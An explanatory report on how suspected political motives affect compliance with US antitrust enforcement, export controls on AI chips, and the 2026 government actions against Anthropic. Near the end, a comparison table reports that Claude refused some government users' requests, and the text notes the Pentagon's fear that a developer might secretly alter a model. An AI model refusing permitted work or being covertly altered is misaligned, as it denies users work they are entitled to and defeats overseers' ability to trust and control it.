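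*DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026) reports that three appeals judges pressed the FTC's lawyer hard at a hearing on April 13, 2026. By April 21 the agency had withdrawn its demand for documents from Media Matters, along with similar demands to two other groups that track misinformation (*FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). It had just settled related claims against major advertisers, so it may no longer have needed the documents. It may also have wanted to avoid a ruling that would bind it in later cases.

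### Carmakers and cannabis companies

In July 2019 Ford and three other carmakers agreed with California to meet emissions limits stricter than those the Trump administration was preparing. Trump attacked the arrangement on Twitter on August 21, and the Antitrust Division opened an investigation the next day. Officials said they wanted to know whether the carmakers had agreed among themselves to sell fewer high-emission cars, which might be illegal even if it reduced pollution.

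The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Preliminary Review of Allegations Concerning the Antitrust Division's Handling of the Automakers* (2024) found too little evidence of improper political influence to justify a fuller review, although the investigation had looked like an obvious response to the president. Officials had already discussed the automakers' agreement on July 30, 2019, and by August 6 career lawyers had drafted a memo saying it might be unlawful. But the investigation opened one day after Trump's tweets, and the inspectors wrote that the timing and apparent rush "gave us pause". A career lawyer had less than two hours to turn the unfinished memo into the basis for an investigation, and told the inspectors that in retrospect the speed had made him suspicious. An official in the department's environment division had also complained by email that some people wanted to "stick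 a finger in the eye of the President". Antitrust officials told the inspectors that they rejected this way of thinking. The official who wrote the email declined an interview, and the inspectors had no power to compel former employees to give one.

Each of the four carmakers told the Antitrust Division under oath that there was no agreement among them. According to *Testimony of John W. Elias* (2020), political appointees then had the staff examine California's plan to buy state vehicles only from carmakers that met its standards. The division closed the case in early 2020. That August, the four companies and Volvo signed binding agreements with California.

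Elias, a career lawyer in the division, also told Congress about ten investigations of mergers between cannabis companies. Elias said Attorney General William Barr had ordered the first in March 2019, against the staff's advice, because Barr disliked the cannabis business. The division issued Second Requests in nine of the ten, and these made up 29% of its total that fiscal year. In one case the merged company would have had 0.35% of the market, and in two others the companies did not compete with each other.

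The division's head, Makan Delrahim, replied that the division had no experience with the cannabis industry and had asked for the meeting with Barr to settle difficult legal questions, Competition Policy International reported. Companies were reluctant to describe their operations because selling cannabis was still a federal crime. The department's ethics office found Delrahim's explanation reasonable and added in its memo, *OSC File Nos. DI-20-000194 and DI-20-000232* (Ragsdale, 2020), that the reviews would have broken no rule even if the allegations were true. A former Antitrust Division lawyer told Just Security that the memo was "not an exoneration; it's an indictment."

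Companies that received a Second Request had almost no way to challenge it. Six of the reviews produced nearly six million documents, and Elias said the staff looked at few of them. The division did not sue to block any of the mergers, but the delay may have done the most harm. MedMen's share price fell by about a third during the review, and its merger with PharmaCann collapsed, which MedMen blamed on unexpected delays in getting approval. A lawyer for another company told Cannabis Business Times that the government's reason for its review had "seemed like an abuse of power at the time".

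Roger Alford, a former deputy to Delrahim, defended the reviews in Just Security's *Regarding Those Marijuana Mergers*. He questioned the accusers' motives, pointing out that Elias had been chief of staff to Bill Baer, President Obama's antitrust chief. Critics had also accused Baer of giving in to politics after he dropped a challenge to the merger of American Airlines and US Airways.

### Complaints from the right

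Republicans made similar accusations against President Biden's FTC. In March 2023, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the FTC of harassing Twitter because Musk had bought the company. The FTC had sent Twitter more than 350 requests in about three months. In one, the agency asked for the names of journalists Musk had allowed to see internal records, which gave Republicans good reason to suspect it cared about more than privacy.

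The FTC replied that it was enforcing a privacy order that Twitter had accepted in May 2022, months before Musk took over. Twitter had paid $150 million at the time to settle charges that it had misused phone numbers and email addresses. Musk had since cut much of the staff, and senior privacy and security officials had resigned, so a neutral regulator would also have had questions. The company asked a federal court to end the order and excuse Musk from testifying, but a judge refused in November 2023. Employees continued to follow the order even though their employer considered it political. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, wrote in February 2024 that they had disregarded Musk's instruction to give outsiders full access to the company's systems, because obeying him would have violated the order.

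Some complaints from the right have succeeded in court. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre that had challenged a subpoena from New Jersey's Democratic attorney general. Media Matters promptly argued that the decision supported its own case against the FTC (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

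The cases so far involve suspected punishment, but officials can also be suspected of doing favours. In January 2025, the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations, and together with Cisco, the largest, they held over 70% of the market.

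That month HPE hired three people to lobby the administration, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). William Levi had helped choose candidates for senior Justice Department posts. Mike Davis was a friend of Gail Slater, the new antitrust chief. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had connections to the vice president. When HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software, the Antitrust Division's lawyers rejected the offer as inadequate. Alford, by then Slater's principal deputy, later testified that Davis had threatened to destroy Slater's job unless she approved a settlement, which Alford had heard from Slater.

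In June 2025 HPE appealed to the department's chief of staff and another senior official, who settled the case less than two weeks before trial. HPE agreed to license the software and sell a small business that, by one estimate, had 0.1% of the market. HPE said it appealed because the division had sent mixed signals and ignored the merger's national security benefits. Several intelligence officials did support the merger.

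The department fired Alford and another deputy, William Rinner, for what it called insubordination, and Slater left in February 2026. Alford said that "cases are being resolved based on political connections, not the legal merits." He had defended Trump's antitrust officials in 2020, which makes his criticism unexpected and more persuasive, though he had just lost his job. In *At Subcommittee Hearing, Former Trump Administration Official Explains How Antitrust Enforcement* (2025), House Judiciary Committee Democrats publicised his testimony to Congress as evidence of corruption, which may have made it less persuasive to Republicans.

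The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a judge to decide whether a federal antitrust settlement is in the public interest. Congress passed the law after critics accused the Nixon administration of going easy on the conglomerate ITT in return for help paying for a Republican convention. Twelve states and the District of Columbia used the review to obtain documents and testimony about the HPE deal. Judge Casey Pitts found that HPE had failed to disclose some of its contacts with officials and that the Justice Department had failed to disclose other remedies it had considered.

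Pitts approved the settlement anyway in August 2026. The law did not allow him to reject it solely because of how the parties had reached it. If he had refused, the department could have dropped the lawsuit and let the merger proceed without conditions. The government might also have lost at trial, since the merged company would have about 27% of the market, below the 30% at which courts generally presume that a merger is illegal. Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reported that some legal experts asked whether the act still had any practical effect, while Ghosh's *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons* refers to its continued viability. The act did expose the lobbying. Pitts wrote that without the states, the public would never have learned that the department's leaders had overruled their staff.

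A newer merger raises the suspicion of favouritism over CNN. Paramount Skydance, whose chief executive is the son of Trump's ally Larry Ellison, agreed to buy CNN's current owner, Warner Bros. Discovery, for $110 billion. Trump had said in December 2025 that any sale of the company should include CNN. Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal* reported that state enforcers sued to block the purchase but settled for concessions. The Tunney Act covers only settlements with the federal government, so the states' settlement did not trigger the kind of review that exposed HPE's lobbying.

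### Lobbying and obedience

No company in these cases openly defied a binding order. AT&T, Media Matters and Twitter went to court, and the carmakers and cannabis companies mostly answered officials' questions. Only HPE is known to have relied heavily on lobbyists with political connections. The cases therefore support only part of the common claim that companies respond to suspected political motives by lobbying rather than disobeying. The companies didn't disobey, but most aren't known to have relied heavily on such lobbying either.

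A company's response probably depends on whether it thinks it can win officials over. Media Matters had little hope of winning over an administration that had publicly attacked it. HPE had advisers who knew the officials personally, and it had a lot of money at stake. If completing a merger is worth $1 billion to a company, advisers who raise the chance of approval by one percentage point are worth $10 million. A company that suspects its rivals of using such advisers has a reason to hire some too, even if it would prefer that nobody did, and the extra lobbying can add to the suspicion of favouritism.

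Merging companies can't legally close their deal until they satisfy a Second Request, so the lack of disobedience in these cases is weak evidence that developers would obey AI safety rules they see as partisan. A developer that quietly skips a safety test isn't held up in the same way. The closest thing to evasion was HPE's incomplete list of its contacts with officials, though HPE argued that the law required nothing more. HPE had no obvious reason to distrust the officials helping it, so distrust probably doesn't explain the gap, but the omission does show how easily a company can neglect a duty to disclose when nobody else is likely to check.

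### Damage to sound cases

Suspicion of political motive seems to do more damage early in a case than at trial. In the government's suit to block AT&T's merger with Time Warner, Judge Richard Leon kept out most of the evidence about the White House, and the government lost because its economic evidence did not persuade him. In the Twitter case, the judge left the Federal Trade Commission's privacy order in place.

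Before trial, officials need documents, willing staff and some cooperation. The FTC lost access to Media Matters' documents because of the agency's apparent motive, and Judge Sooknanan did not have to decide whether advertisers had colluded. But the loss didn't stop the wider investigation, because the advertisers still settled.

The carmakers' case suggests that the appearance of political motive can also hinder an investigation that might have merit. A career lawyer who had worked on the original memo, and still stood by its legal analysis, warned Delrahim that an investigation could "lessen public confidence" in the division. Delrahim told the inspectors that the carmakers' accounts had not matched and that the division could have done more. He also complained that a letter from two other agencies attacking California had made it harder to examine the antitrust questions. The European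 Union later obtained €875 million from some of the same companies over a different agreement on emissions technology. But several of the division's lawyers thought the American case had serious legal flaws, so it may have failed for that reason alone.

### Deterring lawful conduct

An investigation can discourage legal behaviour even if officials never win a case. Suppose a merger would earn two companies $5 million. A full review would cost them $4 million, and the delay would have a 30% chance of ruining the deal. The division normally gives a full review to only 1–2% of reported mergers. At a 1.5% chance of review, the merger is worth about $4.9 million to the companies on average. If a review is certain, they would lose $0.5 million on average, so they have no reason to propose the merger.

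MedMen's collapsed merger fits this reasoning, although cannabis shares fell widely in 2019 and the deal might have failed anyway. Media Matters said the FTC's demand had disrupted its work and discouraged others from dealing with it, and Sooknanan accepted that the group's freedom of speech was suffering irreparable harm. The carmakers, by contrast, signed their agreements with California after the investigation ended. They were large companies, and the investigation was short and required few documents. A start-up or a small research group would probably find it much harder to keep doing something lawful that officials disliked.

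### Cases nobody sees

These cases became public because somebody sued, leaked or testified. Suppose 100 companies suspect that officials are treating them unfairly for political reasons. If 90 give in quietly and 10 sue, a researcher who reads only court records will conclude that companies fight back. The same records may also make political interference look more common than it is, since an ordinary merger review rarely produces a whistleblower.

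HPE's lobbying came to light partly because the Justice Department had already sued, so a judge had to approve the settlement. If HPE's advisers had persuaded officials not to sue, there would have been no settlement to review and no Tunney Act proceeding in which the states could question anyone. A company that dropped a merger or toned down its criticism before officials acted would have left even less evidence.

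## Export controls: evasion, reversals and allied cooperation

The companies in those antitrust cases all did business within reach of American courts. Export controls also have to restrain people who don't, such as a trader in Hong Kong, a data-centre operator in Malaysia or a turbine maker in France. Washington needs many of these people to cooperate, and they have less reason to do so if they think a restriction is meant as a bargaining chip.

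### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to send certain goods, including advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, to certain countries. It also keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of foreign companies that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence. The rules can also apply abroad, for example to a chip made in Taiwan if its design or production relies on American technology, or to a server that a company in Singapore bought lawfully and now wants to resell.

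Export controls on chips can fail at any step of a sale. The chipmaker has to ask who the buyer is, the server assembler and the distributor have to answer honestly, and foreign customs officers have to care about an American rule that may not be part of their own law. For chipmaking machines, the United States also needs other governments to cooperate, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important ones. It restricted its own exports of this equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced similar controls in 2023. If they had refused, Chinese chipmakers could have bought many of the machines from Dutch and Japanese companies.

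### The Soviet gas pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting leaders of Solidarity, an independent trade union. President Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible and stopped American sales of oil and gas equipment to it. West European companies were preparing to supply equipment for a pipeline from Siberia, and many of their turbines and compressors used American technology.

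According to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019), Reagan at first held off applying the ban to European companies, and State Department officials used the possibility that he might to press European governments for other concessions, such as more expensive credit for the Soviet Union. In June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American designs under licence. An American diplomat interviewed by ADST, an oral history association, said this followed a "huge and bloody internal administration debate".

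The European Community (1982) replied that the United States had no right to regulate what European companies did in Europe, and that the ban broke contracts they had signed before it existed. It also pointed out that Washington had imposed the ban under its foreign-policy powers, not its national-security powers. Margaret Thatcher, normally one of Reagan's closest allies, asked in Parliament "whether one very powerful nation can prevent existing contracts from being fulfilled", as Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, recounts. Europeans also noticed that American grain was still being sold to the Soviet Union, because Reagan had ended an embargo on those sales in 1981, as he had promised American farmers. To many of them, the security policy seemed to spare the president's own voters.

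The French government ordered its companies to honour their contracts. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that French, British, Italian and West German companies defied the ban and that the United States cut them off from American oil and gas equipment. Japan, which had a smaller deal at stake, appeared willing to comply. In *Resisting Pipeline Pressures*, Copulos, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the European companies had accepted American limits in their contracts and that the US government should prosecute any company that broke those limits.

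Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982 and announced that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. France immediately denied having agreed to anything. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline, and deliveries to Western Europe under the new contracts began in 1984.

The companies had conflicting orders from two governments and obeyed their own, so their defiance is weak evidence of how they would have behaved if left to themselves. The allies objected mainly because they stood to lose jobs and a supply of gas, not because they suspected Reagan's motives. They would probably have resisted even a president whose sincerity nobody doubted.

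### ZTE and Meng Wanzhou

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American goods to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and banned it from buying American parts for seven years. ZTE stopped most of its operations within a month.

President Trump then wrote on Twitter that too many jobs in China had been lost and that he had told the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business. A day later he connected the case to the trade deal he was negotiating with China. In June the department agreed to replace the ban with a $1 billion fine, another $400 million held in reserve, new management and a team of monitors chosen by the United States. The ban ended in July, after about three months.

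Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross called this the strictest settlement the department had ever reached in an export case, and had said that enforcement was separate from trade. The penalty was severe, but Trump had publicly given trade as a reason, so another company facing a ban could reasonably wonder whether its government might negotiate a way out. The Senate voted with bipartisan support to restore the ban as part of a defence bill, but negotiators removed the provision.

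In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Ten days later, Trump told Reuters that he would "certainly intervene" in the case if that would serve national security or help secure a trade deal. The next day John Demers, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, told senators that the department enforced the law and did not "do trade".

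Meng's lawyers argued in a Canadian court that Trump had turned her into a bargaining chip, and that extraditing her would be an abuse of the court's process. Lawyers for the Canadian government answered that Trump had never intervened and was by then out of office. The judge never had to decide, because in September 2021 Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors and the United States dropped its extradition request. As part of the agreement, she accepted a statement of facts that said she had misled the bank. Trump's remark gave the defence an argument against what seems to have been a sound case, though no one can know whether it would have worked.

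Canada suffered for cooperating. Days after it arrested Meng, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and held them until she went home. An ally that takes such a risk for a law-enforcement request has good reason to object if the president then talks about trading the case away.

### A share of Nvidia's sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier controls. It relented in July, and in August it asked Nvidia for 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China (Caixin Global, 2025). In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25% of the proceeds. He said the sales would have to be consistent with national security (Caixin Global, 2025) and that the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others (Yicai Global, *US Allows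 Nvidia to Sell H200 AI Chips to China*).

Officials defended the sales by pointing out that Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. They also argued that access to older American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and reduce Huawei's sales. That argument may be right, but it does not depend on the payment, and a government that takes a quarter of the proceeds has a financial interest in granting licences. Critics also said that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export-control statute forbids charging for licences. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on such chips as they passed through the United States, which gave it a different legal basis for collecting the money.

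The arrangement has raised very little money. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports a Commerce Department official's testimony to Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that the first shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter the company reported in August, and that its forecast for the next quarter included none. A 25% share of the proceeds from those shipments would be at most about $220 million.

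Congress is now close to limiting the president's ability to make such deals. By December 3, 2026, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Members of both parties support the bills, so in this case suspicion that a security rule is for sale has led to demands for stricter rules.

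### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise by meeting security standards or making an agreement with the US government. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none.

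Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops, was not, and its government protested. Two European commissioners said publicly that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy chips without limits. Their complaint was about rank, and they did not accuse Biden of helping Democrats. A NATO member could resent being in the same tier as most of the world even if it did not doubt his sincerity.

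The partisan accusation came from inside the United States. Nvidia attacked the rule as a last-minute act of the outgoing administration and praised Trump's first-term policy. In April 2025 seven Republican senators urged the Commerce Department to withdraw it, warning that buyers would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. The next month the department announced that it would withdraw the rule, calling it too complex and bad for innovation, and saying it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

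The rule never took effect, but the bureau was slow to rescind it formally. The bureau's regulatory plan for 2026 still listed the rescission as due by the end of the fiscal year in September, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. A foreign data-centre company planning several years ahead had seen one administration publish a worldwide system and the next abandon it within four months. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced licence requirements for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, reviving part of the rule's approach for a shorter list of countries.

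### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most thorough estimate of chip smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its middle estimate is that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips into China with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

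Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first method added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing, reduced the figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. For example, 250,000 detected chips would imply a total of 500,000 if investigators catch half of all smuggled chips, but 2.5 million if they catch a tenth. Epoch AI assumed that they catch about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each probably sold. The middle estimate was 530,000 chips using the first method and 700,000 using the second.

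| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree partly because they share a method. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) built the first estimate, the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed its approach to counting dealers. Trade data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries record goods that travel through a third country.

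Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In March 2026 the FBI arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and prosecutors accused him and two colleagues of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how they allegedly forged documents and set up dummy equipment to pass audits. It also describes arrests the same month over 750 servers worth about $170 million. The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inspectors found about 86,000 of them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

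### Whether distrust causes smuggling

Profit is enough to explain most of this smuggling, without appealing to politics. Epoch AI reports that banned chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a dealer buys servers for $10 million and sells them for $15 million. If the chance of getting caught is 25%, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make the deal unprofitable on average. The risk of prison deters an American executive much more than a broker in Shenzhen, where selling the chips is legal.

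In terms of the compliance inequality, a Chinese buyer probably never felt any duty to obey the American rule, so there was none for distrust to reduce. Smuggling is also much older than the recent disputes. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that China has a long history of smuggling American technology, which has rarely led to penalties.

The timing is also consistent with price and demand driving the smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, when the H20 ban cut off a legal supply. Part of that increase came from better chips, since the number smuggled rose by only about two-thirds. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of chips entered China during the roughly three months of the ban, and grey-market demand seemed to drop when the ban ended. Trust in Washington may also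 have fallen in 2025, but that would not explain why demand eased in July, just as the government began treating the H20 as something to negotiate over.

Distrust could still affect the people between the chipmaker and the buyer. An employee who helped install dummy servers that may fool an auditor knows about the diversion, but may not think it worth risking a job to report it if the government is licensing similar chips for a 25% share. Deals like ZTE's could also make smugglers expect lighter penalties. The smuggling estimates don't capture either effect because they are based on counts of chips and dealers and don't measure opinions. A researcher could look for such an effect by following distributors in several countries and checking whether those that trusted Washington less reported fewer suspicious orders when prices and inspections were the same.

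### The bureau's blacklist and budget

Companies on the Entity List often change their names or trade through new intermediaries, so the list becomes less useful when the bureau stops updating it. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) reports that the bureau added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. After October 2025, the bureau added none for at least nine months. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT were among those awaiting a decision while Washington weighed the risks to trade. The bureau replied that it used many enforcement tools every day.

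The pause followed a truce between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in October 2025. A month earlier, the bureau had extended the blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which it said closed a "significant loophole" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025)). Koren and Spicher estimate that the rule affected about 20,000 Chinese companies. The bureau first suspended it for a year, then extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. At the same time, China extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American companies for another two months.

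This is the clearest case of bargaining over a security rule, because the bureau had just said how much the rule mattered. But the United States also had a security reason to bargain. China had threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and a president could decide in good faith that access to them mattered more than closing the loophole.

At a July 2026 hearing, officials asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Members also questioned the bureau's restriction of Anthropic's models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, said that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. The exchange suggests that doubts about an agency's choices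 can affect its budget, even when the doubters want it to be tougher. Koren and Spicher found that six of the bureau's first seven enforcement actions in 2026 arose from violations involving listed companies, so extra inspectors would also achieve less if the list were out of date.

On November 23, 2026, the bureau added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. The listing came hours after Nvidia's board, at Trump's urging, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang had resigned that month over revelations that included a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

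Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China. The Justice Department was also leading a criminal investigation, which may have contributed to the delay because prosecutors sometimes prefer other agencies to wait. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the evidence had changed or only the politics.

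### Allies and American parts

So far, these reversals have not stopped foreign governments from cooperating. Singaporean police helped American agents inspect Megaspeed in June 2025, and after the listing Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around American controls. Singapore depends on the chip trade and on its reputation with Washington, so it has reasons to help whether or not it trusts Trump.

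However, cooperation can leave an ally exposed. In September 2025, a day after the bureau extended its blacklist to subsidiaries, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands with a Chinese owner on the list. Court documents showed that American officials had earlier told the Dutch that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted an exemption. The Dutch minister attributed the decision to mismanagement, not American pressure. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, which threatened car factories across Europe, and within weeks Washington suspended the subsidiary rule as part of its truce with Beijing. A government might reasonably wait longer before acting next time.

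Companies can respond by removing American parts from their products, a form of exit. The European Community predicted this in 1982, when it warned of "grave doubts" about the United States as a reliable supplier and partner in technology. The Soviet Union announced that it would produce its own 25-megawatt turbine. After Congress placed commercial satellites under strict arms-export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites advertised as free of restricted American parts, and customers launched some of the satellites on Chinese rockets. The company stopped offering them around 2013, after American investigators found that a supplier had wrongly labelled some restricted components as unrestricted.

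Satellite makers mostly wanted to avoid delay and uncertainty, so a sincere but unpredictable rule would have given them the same reason to avoid American technology. Avoiding it is much harder for advanced AI chips, because nearly every factory that can make them uses American machines or software. China is trying anyway, and spends heavily on its own chips and equipment. Chinese buyers would want alternatives under any American president who kept the controls, but each reversal gives companies in friendly countries a reason to want them too.

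## The US government's 2026 actions against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls from AI chips to two new AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to tighten limits on who could use them. Anthropic had already been fighting the Pentagon in court for three months over a nearly opposite demand. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on how the military could use its Claude models, and punished the company when it refused. Only the Commerce Department's order was a safety restriction, but the Pentagon dispute is the main reason people suspected the department's motive.

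### The Pentagon's demand

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

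In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed what followed. The two sides argued in public while politely trading draft contracts in private. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons in democracies.

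On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business.

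Many agencies acted the same day. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of doing business with the company. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no defence role. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in place.

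### Two courts and the same evidence

Hegseth's formal designation of March 3 rested on two statutes. Challenges under one of them must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. The lawsuits eventually led to opposite rulings.

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. In a retaliation case, once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a punishment, officials must prove that they would have imposed the punishment anyway. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's refusal to sign was reason enough. Lin disagreed. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years, and she found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In an internal memo justifying the designation, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly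 hostile manner through the press". Its lawyers also said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, which implied that signing would not have prevented the designation.

The day after the designation, the official who wrote that memo emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". An official would be unlikely to write that to someone they suspected of sabotage.

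Lin also ruled that Hegseth had misused the statute and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. But she accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers, and she rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation under the other statute. They agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes their argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's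 January essay. Hegseth acted only after Amodei refused the clause. Katsas and Rao also found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and had let it respond afterwards, which the statute allows in urgent cases.

The judges were largely looking at the same events.

| Event | Judge Lin | Katsas and Rao |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon worked with Anthropic for years | It had tolerated the restrictions, so they can't explain the punishment | It had tolerated the advocacy, so that can't explain the punishment |
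| Claude refused some government users' requests | A health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem | Claude might not do what the military needs |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about Claude's use in an overseas operation | Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object | The Pentagon was left unsure whether Claude would perform |
| Hegseth attacked Anthropic online | He tied the punishment to the company's rhetoric | Despite the insults, he was complaining about the contract |

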